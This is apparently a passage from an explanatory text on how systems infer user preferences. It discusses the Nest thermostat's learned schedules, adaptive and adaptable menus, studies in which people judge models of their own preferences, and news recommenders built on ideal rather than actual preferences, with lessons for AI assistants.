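Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested a variant in which the assistant showed a draft summary with each question, and the simulated user could either answer the question or comment on the draft. For summaries of patents, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100%. The researchers doubt that real users would put in this much effort. Their simulated user also started with a written list of what it wanted, so the test leaves out another possible benefit: seeing a draft may help people notice that they want something they had not thought to ask for.

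## The Nest thermostat and menus that adapt themselves

The owner of a programmable thermostat has to enter the temperature she wants at each time of day and on each day of the week. Many owners never enter a schedule, and others give up on theirs when their routines change and hold the house at one temperature. The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011, builds the schedule from the temperature changes people make by hand. It cost $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40, and it was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning.

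### What the thermostat asked and what it inferred

Owners had to answer few questions when they installed the Nest. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Nest Thermostat*, early owners entered a ZIP code, which the device used to look up the weather, and set temperatures for when they were at home and away. Google bought Nest in 2014, and its guide *How to set up your Nest thermostat (3rd gen or earlier)* lists questions about language, wiring, fuel and type of heating before the app's temperature settings. Most of these questions are about the building rather than anyone's preferences.

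Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes trials before the launch in which the company gave users a ready-made schedule. They over-adjusted the temperature in response and ended up with schedules that wasted more energy than if they had started with none. They were also unhappy when the thermostat chose an economical temperature they had never set. Nest therefore started with a blank schedule and filled it only with temperatures that somebody had chosen.

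The Nest thermostat used each turn of the dial as evidence of what the household wanted at that time on that day. A separate feature, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving temperature when a motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours. A 2014 redesign also used a lack of adjustments as evidence, on the assumption that people who leave the dial alone are satisfied.

### How an exception became a rule

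When someone turns the dial, the Nest thermostat records the time and the temperature but not the reason. In Scientific American's *Living with the Nest thermostat #1*, an owner describes installing the device just before people came over to watch the Olympics. The thermostat added that day's unusual temperature to its schedule, and he had to remove it by hand.

Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* explains how thermostats up to the third generation generalise from users' adjustments. For about the first week, the thermostat is sensitive to every adjustment. After that, it needs at least two similar changes to form a new rule, and the days on which they fall determine how widely the rule applies.

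| Similar changes on | Days on which the schedule changes |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

Suppose a couple turn the heating up at 9 p.m. on Friday and Saturday because a friend is staying. The thermostat uses those two evenings to set the temperature for the whole week, including the five evenings when nobody touched the dial.

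Waiting for a second change works well only if exceptions are independent. In an invented example, if a household needs an unusual temperature on one evening in ten, two such evenings in a row would occur by chance 1% of the time. But a guest who is there on Friday is likely to be there on Saturday. If one unusual evening makes the next one 60% likely, two in a row would occur 6% of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but make the thermostat slower to follow real changes. Nest Labs gives the example of an owner who wanted 72°F at 9 a.m. in December and 69°F a few weeks later, a change the original algorithm would have missed.

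### Living with a learned schedule

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a diary for three weeks, and eight of those ten had owned the Nest for less than three weeks when they started the diary. The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households. Most participants were affluent and keen on technology, so they may have been more patient with the Nest than other buyers would be.

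Most of them liked the thermostat overall, but mainly for its design, the phone app and the record of energy use. They disagreed about the learning. Nine thought the thermostat remembered their temperatures well enough, and many of these kept regular hours or steady settings. Eight thought the learning worked badly.

One of the eight had been content in February, but by August he was thinking of removing the device. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the thermostat added the change to its schedule. "We don't live by the clock," he told the researchers. Another participant had the opposite complaint, and called the thermostat "arrogant" because it did not keep to a temperature chosen for the evening.

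Owners also misunderstood the device. One deleted the temporary changes it had stored, found that it stopped learning, and assumed this was his fault. Another was working at home when the room reached about 80°F because Auto-Away had treated the house as empty. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours in case that had not worked. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, and regretted turning Auto-Away off.

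Some people changed their behaviour to influence what the thermostat learned. Nest encouraged this in a British guide that told owners to "teach it well" in the first week. One of Yang and Newman's participants found that his first schedule was "all over the map", erased it, and then made no more than three adjustments a day. He was now adjusting the thermostat partly to train it, so his adjustments no longer simply showed when he felt hot or cold. Nest Labs had a related problem when it simulated the 2014 redesign. Where learning was left on, owners' adjustments were partly reactions to the learned schedule, so it used data from owners who had turned learning off soon after installation.

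Most participants expected the thermostat to save energy, but many adjusted it for comfort, and the app made that easier. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, rather than adjust it, but with the Nest she changed the temperature. Another owner saw in the energy record that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and it ran for six or seven. He accepted being less comfortable because it was his "conscious decision".

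His new setting is probably closer to what he wants on reflection than a schedule based on adjustments he made when uncomfortable would be. But this is one man's account, and five other participants said they preferred comfort to savings.

Many owners checked the schedule and the energy record at first, but most paid less attention to both once they had settled on a schedule. This makes an untouched dial hard to interpret, because the data look the same whether the owner is satisfied or has stopped checking.

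Nest Labs tested its redesign in a six-week field trial. The company told all participants they were getting a new version, but gave half of them the old algorithm. People with the new algorithm adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited the schedule 31% less often. Any loss of interest in the thermostat over time would have affected both groups, so the difference suggests that the new algorithm suited people better. In a survey afterwards, 46% of the people with the new algorithm preferred the new version, but so did 36% of those who had unknowingly kept the old one. Much of the stated preference therefore had nothing to do with how the redesign worked.

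### Menus that rearrange themselves

Software menus allow a more controlled comparison. Researchers call an interface adaptive if the system changes it and adaptable if the user does. Microsoft Word 2000 had adaptive menus, which first opened as a short list of commands. Word added commands to this list when the user picked them from the full menu and removed those that went unused for a while.

In *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software*, McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002) gave 20 Word users a version with menus they could customise themselves for four weeks. Users started with six commands, added the ones they wanted, and could bring back the full menus with a single click. Of the 19 people with complete logs, 14 spent at least half their time in the version they had built. By the end, 13 of the 20 ranked that version above standard Word, with or without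 adaptive menus. Participants felt less in control of the software when they went back to the adaptive menus. Seven had not realised that Word's short menus were adapting to them, so they could not make sense of commands that appeared and disappeared.

These results can't show how much of the benefit came from control, because everyone used the versions in the same order and the personal version was also much smaller than the standard one.

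*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) measured how quickly people selected menu items in a laboratory. With each type of menu, 27 students selected 200 items in a prescribed order, took a break, and then repeated the sequence. The sequence came from an office assistant's use of Word, with the commands relabelled as cities, drinks and so on. Each menu had four places at the top for quick access. In the static menu, the researchers filled these with the items the sequence would use most. In the adaptive menu, the software kept two frequently used and two recently used items there. In the adaptable menu, the places started empty and students could fill them during the break.

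| Menu | Second round, all 27 students | Second round, the 22 who customised | Ranked best overall | Ranked most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 | 15 |

Designers could rarely match the static menu, because the researchers knew in advance what each student would select. Students who customised their own menus were just as fast. The adaptive menu also put useful items at the top, but the items moved, so students could not rely on remembering where they were. Six complained about this inconsistency. A test of how well the software predicted the next selection would not have detected this problem.

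Control also affected how people judged the menus, apart from any gain in speed. Sixteen students thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although those who used it first were slower with it than with the static one. Fifteen students ranked the adaptable menu first and eight ranked the adaptive menu first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When people customise

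Adaptable designs depend on people adapting them. Five of the 27 students did not customise their menus properly, even though they had a break set aside for it and there was a bonus for the fastest third. Four of those five had used the adaptable menu first. Findlater and McGrenere suggest that people need to see a well-organised menu before they understand the value of making one. A follow-up experiment in *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) tested whether earlier exposure makes people more willing to customise, but it had low statistical power and found no significant effect.

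Customising also took students an average of 142 seconds. Those who customised then saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. The office assistant made about 200 selections from these menus in four weeks, so recovering the time spent customising would have taken about five months. Compared with an unsorted menu, customising saved about 83 seconds per 200 selections, and recovering the time would have taken about seven weeks. On these rough figures, a busy person may be sensible to leave the settings alone.

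Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, found that people customise at particular moments. Over four months, she studied 51 staff at a computing project at MIT, from secretaries to systems programmers. The most common barrier was lack of time, mentioned by 63%, and 33% said the software was too hard to modify. But 43% had customised after noticing that they kept repeating the same actions, and 43% had done so after a system update made them want the old behaviour back. Something had become too annoying for 41%, and 39% had seen a colleague do something they liked. All the staff she studied had borrowed at least some of their settings from other people.

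These staff had unusually customisable software, so the percentages would probably be lower elsewhere. Without such triggers, the staff were most likely to customise when they first learned the software, but Mackay points out that people know too little at that stage to choose well. A better time to ask than sign-up would be after a user has made the same correction several times, or just after an update has changed something they relied on.

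### Suggestions that need approval

Repeated corrections also give the system enough data to propose a change. In a mixed-initiative design, the system and the user share control. For example, the system may suggest a change and let the user decide whether to accept it. Findlater and McGrenere proposed a menu that periodically suggests items to add or remove. Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004), in *What role can adaptive support play in an adaptable system?*, simulated users whose customisations varied in efficiency, and used the results to suggest how a system could help people customise better.

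The fourth-generation Nest thermostat can apply learned changes to its schedule automatically, suggest them for approval, or leave the schedule alone, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. A sample notification from Google reads "Update Comfort temp to 70?" and gives the reason that the household seems to like it a little warmer. Google's *Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen) Pro Installation and Configuration Guide* (2026) says that users receive a notice of each change even in automatic mode, and can erase what the thermostat has learned. Older models rely more on owners correcting the schedule afterwards. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* says that owners can edit the schedule by hand and that the learning does not alter those edits.

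Yang and Newman suggest asking for even less, with a method they call exception flagging. The thermostat would learn from adjustments as usual, and the owner would mark only the ones it should ignore, such as a change for a guest. They worry that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, since a visitor may end up staying for months. Asking for confirmation later, when a pattern is visible, reduces that problem, but by then the owner may have stopped paying attention and may approve the change without much thought. Approval is also ambiguous in a shared home, because any member of the household's Google Home account can accept a suggestion, even if only that person wanted the house warmer.

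### From thermostats to assistants

An assistant could make the same mistake with the grant writer as the thermostat did with the visiting daughter. In the week after a rejection, she asks for gentler comments on two drafts. If the assistant treats this as a lasting preference, it will be too soft on her next application. Conversation makes the error easier to prevent, because she can add "just this week" or the assistant can ask whether she wants the same tone in future. If it doesn't ask, her later silence is as hard to interpret as an untouched dial. And if she discovers that passing remarks affect later replies, she may start choosing her words to train the assistant, just as the thermostat owner used three adjustments a day to train his thermostat.

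The menu experiment's speed results apply mainly to an assistant's buttons and menus, because people do not find information in a written reply by remembering its position. Learning is also simpler for a thermostat, because it controls one number and the same situations recur every week. People can feel an error and correct it by turning the dial. An assistant has to work out which of a user's varied requests are similar enough to form a pattern. If it wrongly infers that she is a beginner, it may simplify its answers for months, and she may never find out what it left out.

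## Studies that let people judge a model of their own preferences

Users can correct a wrong inference only if they can see it. Some researchers have therefore built a model of each person's preferences, shown it to that person and asked whether it represents them. This comes closer to measuring what people want on reflection than predicting their next click does, because people can reject a model even if it predicts their choices well.

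In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people judge models of their own preferences at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens with surplus food call the charity, a dispatcher picks an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, so somebody had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need. The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, counting one couple as a single participant. Over a year, 15 completed all the individual sessions.

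### Two models of each person

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated organisations should get a donation. The descriptions of the organisations covered up to eight factors, including travel time, neighbourhood poverty rate, organisation size and weeks since the last donation.

The system learned a weight for each factor from these answers. An organisation's value to the participant is the weighted sum of its scores, as in FaST, the questionnaire based on sample replies. The model assumes that a person's judgement varies randomly around this value, so choices between organisations of similar value are harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant's weights are 2 for poverty and −1.5 for travel time, and that both factors are scored from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area (poverty 0.8, travel 0.6)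 is worth 0.7, and a nearby one in a better-off area (poverty 0.3, travel 0.2) is worth 0.3. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance that she picks the distant pantry is 66%.

In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. They adjusted the rules after trying them on three to five pairs of organisations. The rules could award points in steps or ignore a factor, whereas the learned model gave every factor a linear effect.

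Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model, so that it also reflected what they had worked out while writing rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, this volunteer decided that size should not matter, and then used the new questions to test that principle on particular cases.

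In the third session, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes, participants compared the two models. The researchers labelled them "Model X" and "Model Y" and drew both as graphs on the same scale. Each participant had also answered 50 new questions, and a researcher went through all those on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose the model that better represented their thinking, and only afterwards learned which was which.

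### Which model people chose

*WeBuildAI* reports that ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. If everyone had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that one method is better.

Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned model matched an average of 83% of the new answers, compared with 78% for the rules. The learned model did better for ten people, the rules did better for three, and the two tied for one. But the learned model had an advantage, because the new questions had the same format as the ones used to train it. Results also varied widely between people. For one volunteer, the learned model matched only 56% of answers, while the rules matched 80%.

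Many people who chose the learned model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it balanced the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who chose their own rules said the rules weighed the relevant factors better and left out irrelevant ones. The learned models included patterns they disagreed with, such as giving organisations more weight the larger they were.

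The fifth, a manager at a recipient organisation, rejected the learned model. It matched 90% of his answers and his rules matched 76%, so anyone choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

One member of staff faced the same conflict but made the opposite choice, preferring the learned model to her own rules. Her rules favoured organisations serving poorer areas, but the paired questions made her think of daily operations and give more weight to travel time. She liked her rules as a push to think beyond operations, but judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Other participants found answering the questions more emotional than writing rules, because the questions reminded them of real organisations. Participants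 expressed different preferences in the two formats, as Slovic's experiments would suggest, and had to decide which to endorse.

People are not always good at judging models of their own preferences, as Ellis and Huang found when they asked people which AI agent had predicted them better. Participants at the charity had more help, because they saw the specific cases in which the models differed. But that study compared models built from two ways of asking people questions, and neither model resembles a profile that a system builds by watching someone for months.

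### What real decisions would have taught the algorithm

The charity did have a record of behaviour in its dispatchers' past allocations, where 20% of organisations had received 70% of donations. Nobody had planned this. Dispatchers were busy and tended to remember organisations they had used recently. An algorithm trained to imitate them would have learned the same habit.

Lee and colleagues instead had all 23 learned or written models vote on each donation, with the staff's models holding 46% of the votes. They ran this algorithm on 1,760 past donations and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number and 100 when one receives everything. The index was 42 with the algorithm and 68 with the dispatchers. The median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. This was a simulation, and volunteers, donors and recipients had votes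 too, so it does not show what the dispatchers alone would have endorsed. It does show how much a model built from considered answers can differ from one that copies habits.

Staff had also misjudged volunteers from partial evidence. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One staff member wondered whether the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

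### Five questions about phone permissions

Few phone or assistant users would sit through several hours of interviews. In *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested a much quicker method on 72 people using their own Android phones. Their "personalised privacy assistant" asks a few questions, assigns the user to a privacy profile and recommends which apps should lose access to data such as location or contacts.

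The team's earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), explains how they built the profiles. They collected the permission settings of 84 other Android users. Android allowed these permissions by default, so a permission left on could mean that the user approved of it or didn't know about it. For a week, the researchers therefore sent each user a daily message about how often apps had accessed their data. They kept only the settings that the user had changed deliberately or that belonged to apps the user had opened.

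A clustering algorithm sorted the 84 people into seven profiles. One contained 67 people who were generally permissive, and another contained two who denied most requests. A new user answers at most five yes-or-no questions, which a decision tree chooses to tell the profiles apart. The questions concern apps already on her phone and show how often those apps have accessed the relevant data. The assistant then lists the permissions it recommends turning off, and she can turn any of them back on before accepting.

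In the final study, users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. They then received daily reminders about what their apps were doing and changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. According to a university press release, *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), 49 people used the assistant and 23 did not.

### Accuracy or deference

A user may accept a recommendation because it fits her, because she trusts whoever made it, or because accepting is easier than checking. One participant in the draft study said the assistant replaced 10 to 20 clicks with one. The recommended settings were already filled in, which made users somewhat more likely to keep them, as they are with defaults.

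The draft covers 51 people, 29 of whom used the assistant. Sixteen of the 29 received recommendations. Seven accepted all of them, seven accepted some, and two rejected the only one they got. Of the seven who accepted everything, five said the recommendations matched their preferences and five said they trusted the assistant; some gave both reasons. Those who refused recommendations mostly said the change would restrict or break an app, which suggests they had thought about the change.

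An acceptance rate can overstate how many recommendations fit, because users may defer to the assistant and accept some without checking. Suppose they accept a share f this way, and accept the rest only if they fit. The acceptance rate is then f + (1 − f)·a, where a is the share of checked recommendations that fit. If users check every recommendation, a rate of 78.7% means that 78.7% fit. If they accept half without checking, 57% of the others fit, and if they accept 70% without checking, only 29% of the others do. To estimate f, researchers could give some users recommendations from a randomly chosen profile and see how many they accept. Liu and colleagues compared the assistant with no assistant, which cannot separate the effect of good advice from the effect of getting any advice.

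The reminders are a better test than the initial acceptance because they gave users new information and a reason to review their settings. In the draft study, assistant users turned off another 36 permissions and turned 18 back on during the six days of reminders, so they were not ignoring the controls. Users also tend to notice a wrongly denied permission because an app stops working. The low reversal rate is therefore fair evidence that users found most of the adopted settings at least tolerable, although six days is too short for them to encounter every feature of every app.

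Neither figure includes what the assistant missed. On the day they saw the recommendations, users in the draft study turned off 123 recommended permissions and another 85 that the assistant had not mentioned, so it had identified only 59% of the permissions they denied that day. The acceptance rate also leaves out the 13 assistant users who received no recommendations. Some of them were probably content to allow everything, but the rate would be the same if the assistant had put them in the wrong profile.

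Results are mixed on the most direct measure, how comfortable people were with their settings at the end. The draft found no significant difference between assistant users and the control group. Spice reports that assistant users were more comfortable in the larger final study, but does not say by how much. The draft study's participants had all unlocked their phones' system software, and most were young men with a strong interest in privacy, so they may have been more willing than most people to reject bad advice.

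### The same kidney dilemma, ten times

Asking people to judge a model of their preferences assumes that they have settled views to compare it with. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how settled such views are by asking people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

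Each session had 60 questions, and the same six cases appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the details so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In one case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependant, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Across all the answers, 63% favoured the first patient.

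When nearly everyone agreed on a case, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In controversial cases, the researchers report, they departed from it about 10% to 18% of the time. In the three such cases in the second study, the average was 12% to 14%. Two answers from the same person differ from each other more often than either departs from her usual answer. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time and departs from it at random, her answers on two given days will differ 24% of the time.

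Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In the second study's controversial cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one case they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they kept to it. Their answers were also less stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Some people may have been indifferent. Someone who picks at random between equal options can still have stable values, although the choice matters to the patients.

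Close calls also give a model the most information about how someone trades one factor against another. The uncertainty-sampling rule described earlier, which selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict, would therefore select the questions with these unstable answers.

To see how this affects a fitted model, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an artificial chooser that followed a fixed rule without error.

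| Models compared | Average agreement, first study | Average agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial chooser, two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same person, two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Two models of the same person, fitted on different days, disagree about one pair in five. More than half of that disagreement would arise even if the person were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to identify the person's rule exactly. The researchers take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But random slips would have the same effect, because the artificial chooser used for comparison made none.

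Models of two different people also agree almost as often as two models of the same person. The table understates this gap, because the models of different people used up to ten times as many answers and so contained less noise. Even so, a stranger's model would get about three-quarters of cases right, and a person who checked only a few cases might accept it as her own.

These participants had no stake in the outcome, and someone choosing a tone for her assistant may be more or less consistent than they were. But the results support the decision at 412 Food Rescue to collect answers on more than one occasion. Lee and colleagues noticed that the learned models were less accurate for people who said they applied their rules inconsistently. No fixed model can match every answer from a person who answers the same question differently at different times, so some of a model's apparent errors may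 come from the person's inconsistency.

### Checking a written profile

A language model can describe a user in sentences, as ChatGPT's memory summary does, and sentences are easier to read than a graph of weights. Suppose the grant writer opens her profile and finds "prefers encouraging feedback". She may leave it there because it is true some weeks, or because she can't tell how it will affect what the assistant does. She could judge it better by comparing two sets of comments on her draft, one written with that sentence in her profile and one without, and choosing between them before learning which was which. If she chose again two weeks later, the assistant's developer would also know whether her first choice had depended on the day.

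Users who leave a profile unedited may agree with it or may not have checked it, and the same is true of users who accept a permission setting. With participants' consent, researchers could insert a few sentences from other people's profiles and count how many the users leave in. If users left in half of the false sentences, their approval of the true ones would mean little. Deleting a sentence doesn't always mean it is wrong, either. The grant writer might remove an accurate sentence about her rejected applications because she does not want the company to keep it.

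## A news recommender trained on what people ideally want to read

Most users won't spend much time checking a profile. A developer can instead ask a sample of people what they would like to want, and train a model to predict those answers for everyone else. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues did this for news in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They distinguish a person's actual preference from her ideal preference, the one she would like to have. Someone may be drawn to political clickbait but wish she preferred careful reporting. An ideal preference resembles a reflective preference, but people in this study stated theirs after seeing only a social media post about each article.

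### Two targets from the same evidence

In the training study, 898 people saw 52 of these posts. On 100-point scales, they rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

The researchers set aside ten articles as possible recommendations, choosing them by the size of the gaps between people's actual and ideal ratings. For each one, they trained two random forests, models that combine many decision trees, one to predict the actual rating and the other to predict the ideal rating. Both models used the same 84 inputs, the "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42 articles. New users could then get either kind of recommendation without answering questions about their ideals.

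The inputs were people's own estimates of what they would do, used in place of actual clicks and bookmarks. The design separates the choice of what evidence to collect about a user from the choice of what to predict from it. In the later experiment, changing what the system predicted from the same evidence changed the recommended article for more than half of the people. A system can therefore learn from people's behaviour without being designed to produce more of the same behaviour.

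In the earlier model of noise and bias, this method can correct a bias that most users share. If clicks usually understate how much criticism people want by 2.5 points, a model trained on ideal ratings can learn to add those points back. But if the grant writer's clicks are biased in a way that other people's aren't, the model will still predict her preferences incorrectly.

The predictions were off by about 25 points on average. The article with the highest prediction was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Personalising the choice, instead of picking the article with the highest average rating, raised people's actual ratings by 6.6 points but their ideal ratings by only 3.2. A single list of worthwhile articles for everyone might therefore provide much of the benefit. The experiment did not test this, because its control group got random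 articles.

### What readers chose and how they felt afterwards

In the experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and then each got one recommendation, which was the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. Both types of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The preregistered main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the personalised groups for whom the two models picked different articles. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a salacious paternity scandal.

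Participants could choose to read the recommended article or one picked at random from the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings did not come only from people who had chosen it.

| Measure (seven-point scale unless marked) | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
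| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and ten of the researchers' eleven registered predictions were correct. The eleventh was that the actual-preference group would be keener to read similar articles in future, but it was not.

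The ratings apply only when people read the recommended article, and 60% of the ideal-preference group would rather have had a random one. The advantage of the ideal-preference recommendations almost disappears in a rough calculation that accounts for this. If a rating of 1 means no benefit, reading the ideal-preference article brought an average benefit of 2.91 points and reading the actual-preference article brought 2.20. Multiplied by the share of people who chose each article, these become 1.16 and 1.14. The calculation assumes that people who chose the article benefited as much as those who didn't, and that an unread article has no value.

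Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed a recommender to deal with this problem. In their model, each item has some lasting value, called enrichment, and some immediate appeal, called temptation. Users choose by a weighted sum of the two, and their options include things they could do elsewhere. The system recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user picks something else. For someone who might otherwise gamble online, that could be an entertaining science programme. For a student who should be revising, it could be a dull video, because he would then be more likely to return to his notes.

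Their system estimates enrichment and temptation from ratings and choices together, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations, it outperformed systems that used only ratings or only clicks. One simulation used real MovieLens ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks.

### Better off, or more respectable?

The largest gains in the news experiment were on questions that closely resemble the one used to train the ideal-preference model. Someone who says she would ideally read about personal finance will probably also say that reading about it made her better off. Both answers may partly reflect what she thinks a sensible person would say.

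Willingness to pay and to return are less closely tied to that question, and the differences were small, at 35 cents a month and 0.18 points. The payments were also hypothetical, and almost half of the people in a pilot study would have paid nothing. Another reason for caution is that, in an experiment by Schleef (2026), the amount people were willing to pay for an algorithm built from their own risk preferences depended little on how much they stood to gain from it.

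Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. They had 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants found these feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement. People choosing for someone else have less reason to flatter themselves, but they may also pick worthier reading than they would want for themselves. The researchers excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences matched, so the results are of little use for estimating how common the gap is.

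Khambatta and colleagues also measured reactions to only one article in one session, and a reader who likes one article about personal finance may be bored after several more. The researchers chose the ten articles for their large gaps, which probably made the differences bigger than they would be in an ordinary feed. However, they point out that a company with more data could predict preferences more accurately, which would make the differences bigger in practice.

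### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In a feed, unlike a single article, each item can lead to another. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which judges their happiness by how much they consume. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from a profit motive.

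Two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, control how much the user consumes. After each item, there is a probability p, called the content's "moreishness", that the item hooks her impulsive self and she moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Consuming an item also means giving up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

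A session has two phases. The reflective self wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and each brings a net value of v − W. After that, the impulsive self continues for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, which cost W each and bring nothing. So the expected totals are:

- Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected value is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W = 1 and v = 1.5.

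| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Original, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |

A user who reads six items in a session may end up better or worse off than before, and the platform can't tell which from the length of the session. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to stop reading, her use rises steadily until she abruptly quits.

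Moreish content can still be good for people if it is also more valuable. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.8p. The value to the user then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls after that, while use keeps growing until p reaches about 0.86. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when the impulsive self plays no part, because some content takes longer to give people what they came for. The researchers' example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads a simple answer over several replies would have the same effect.

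A platform can estimate moreishness, p, by asking people how many items they want to watch. If they want five and watch seven, the two extra items give p/(1 − p) = 2, so p is two-thirds. The platform can also check whether longer sessions coincide with fewer people opening the app, or insert breaks and see how many people leave.

The model assumes that what users want on reflection is what counts. Beshears and colleagues say behaviour alone cannot settle whether that is right. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and it leaves out habits. A person with a strong habit might keep opening the app even when each visit makes her worse off.

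### Return visits as a sign of value

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose learning from when people come back. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that the pull of a merely moreish session fades quickly, while a useful one keeps bringing people back for longer. In their model, a session that took place t days ago raises the user's current rate of visits by

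α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that the session directly triggers through impulse and usefulness, respectively. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, which the researchers set to 4 and 1 in most of their simulations.

Suppose an evening of gossip videos has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and an evening of useful videos has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half a visit on average, so counting visits would not tell them apart. But just after the session, the gossip raises the visit rate by 1.7 a day and the useful videos raise it by 0.8. A day later, the increases are 0.07 and 0.15.

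Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data of this kind can separate impulse from usefulness. One condition, which real feeds may not meet, is that the content shown does not depend on when the user visited before. In simulations, their system found the most useful items. A system that optimised for a mixture of impulse and usefulness achieved little more than half as much value, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

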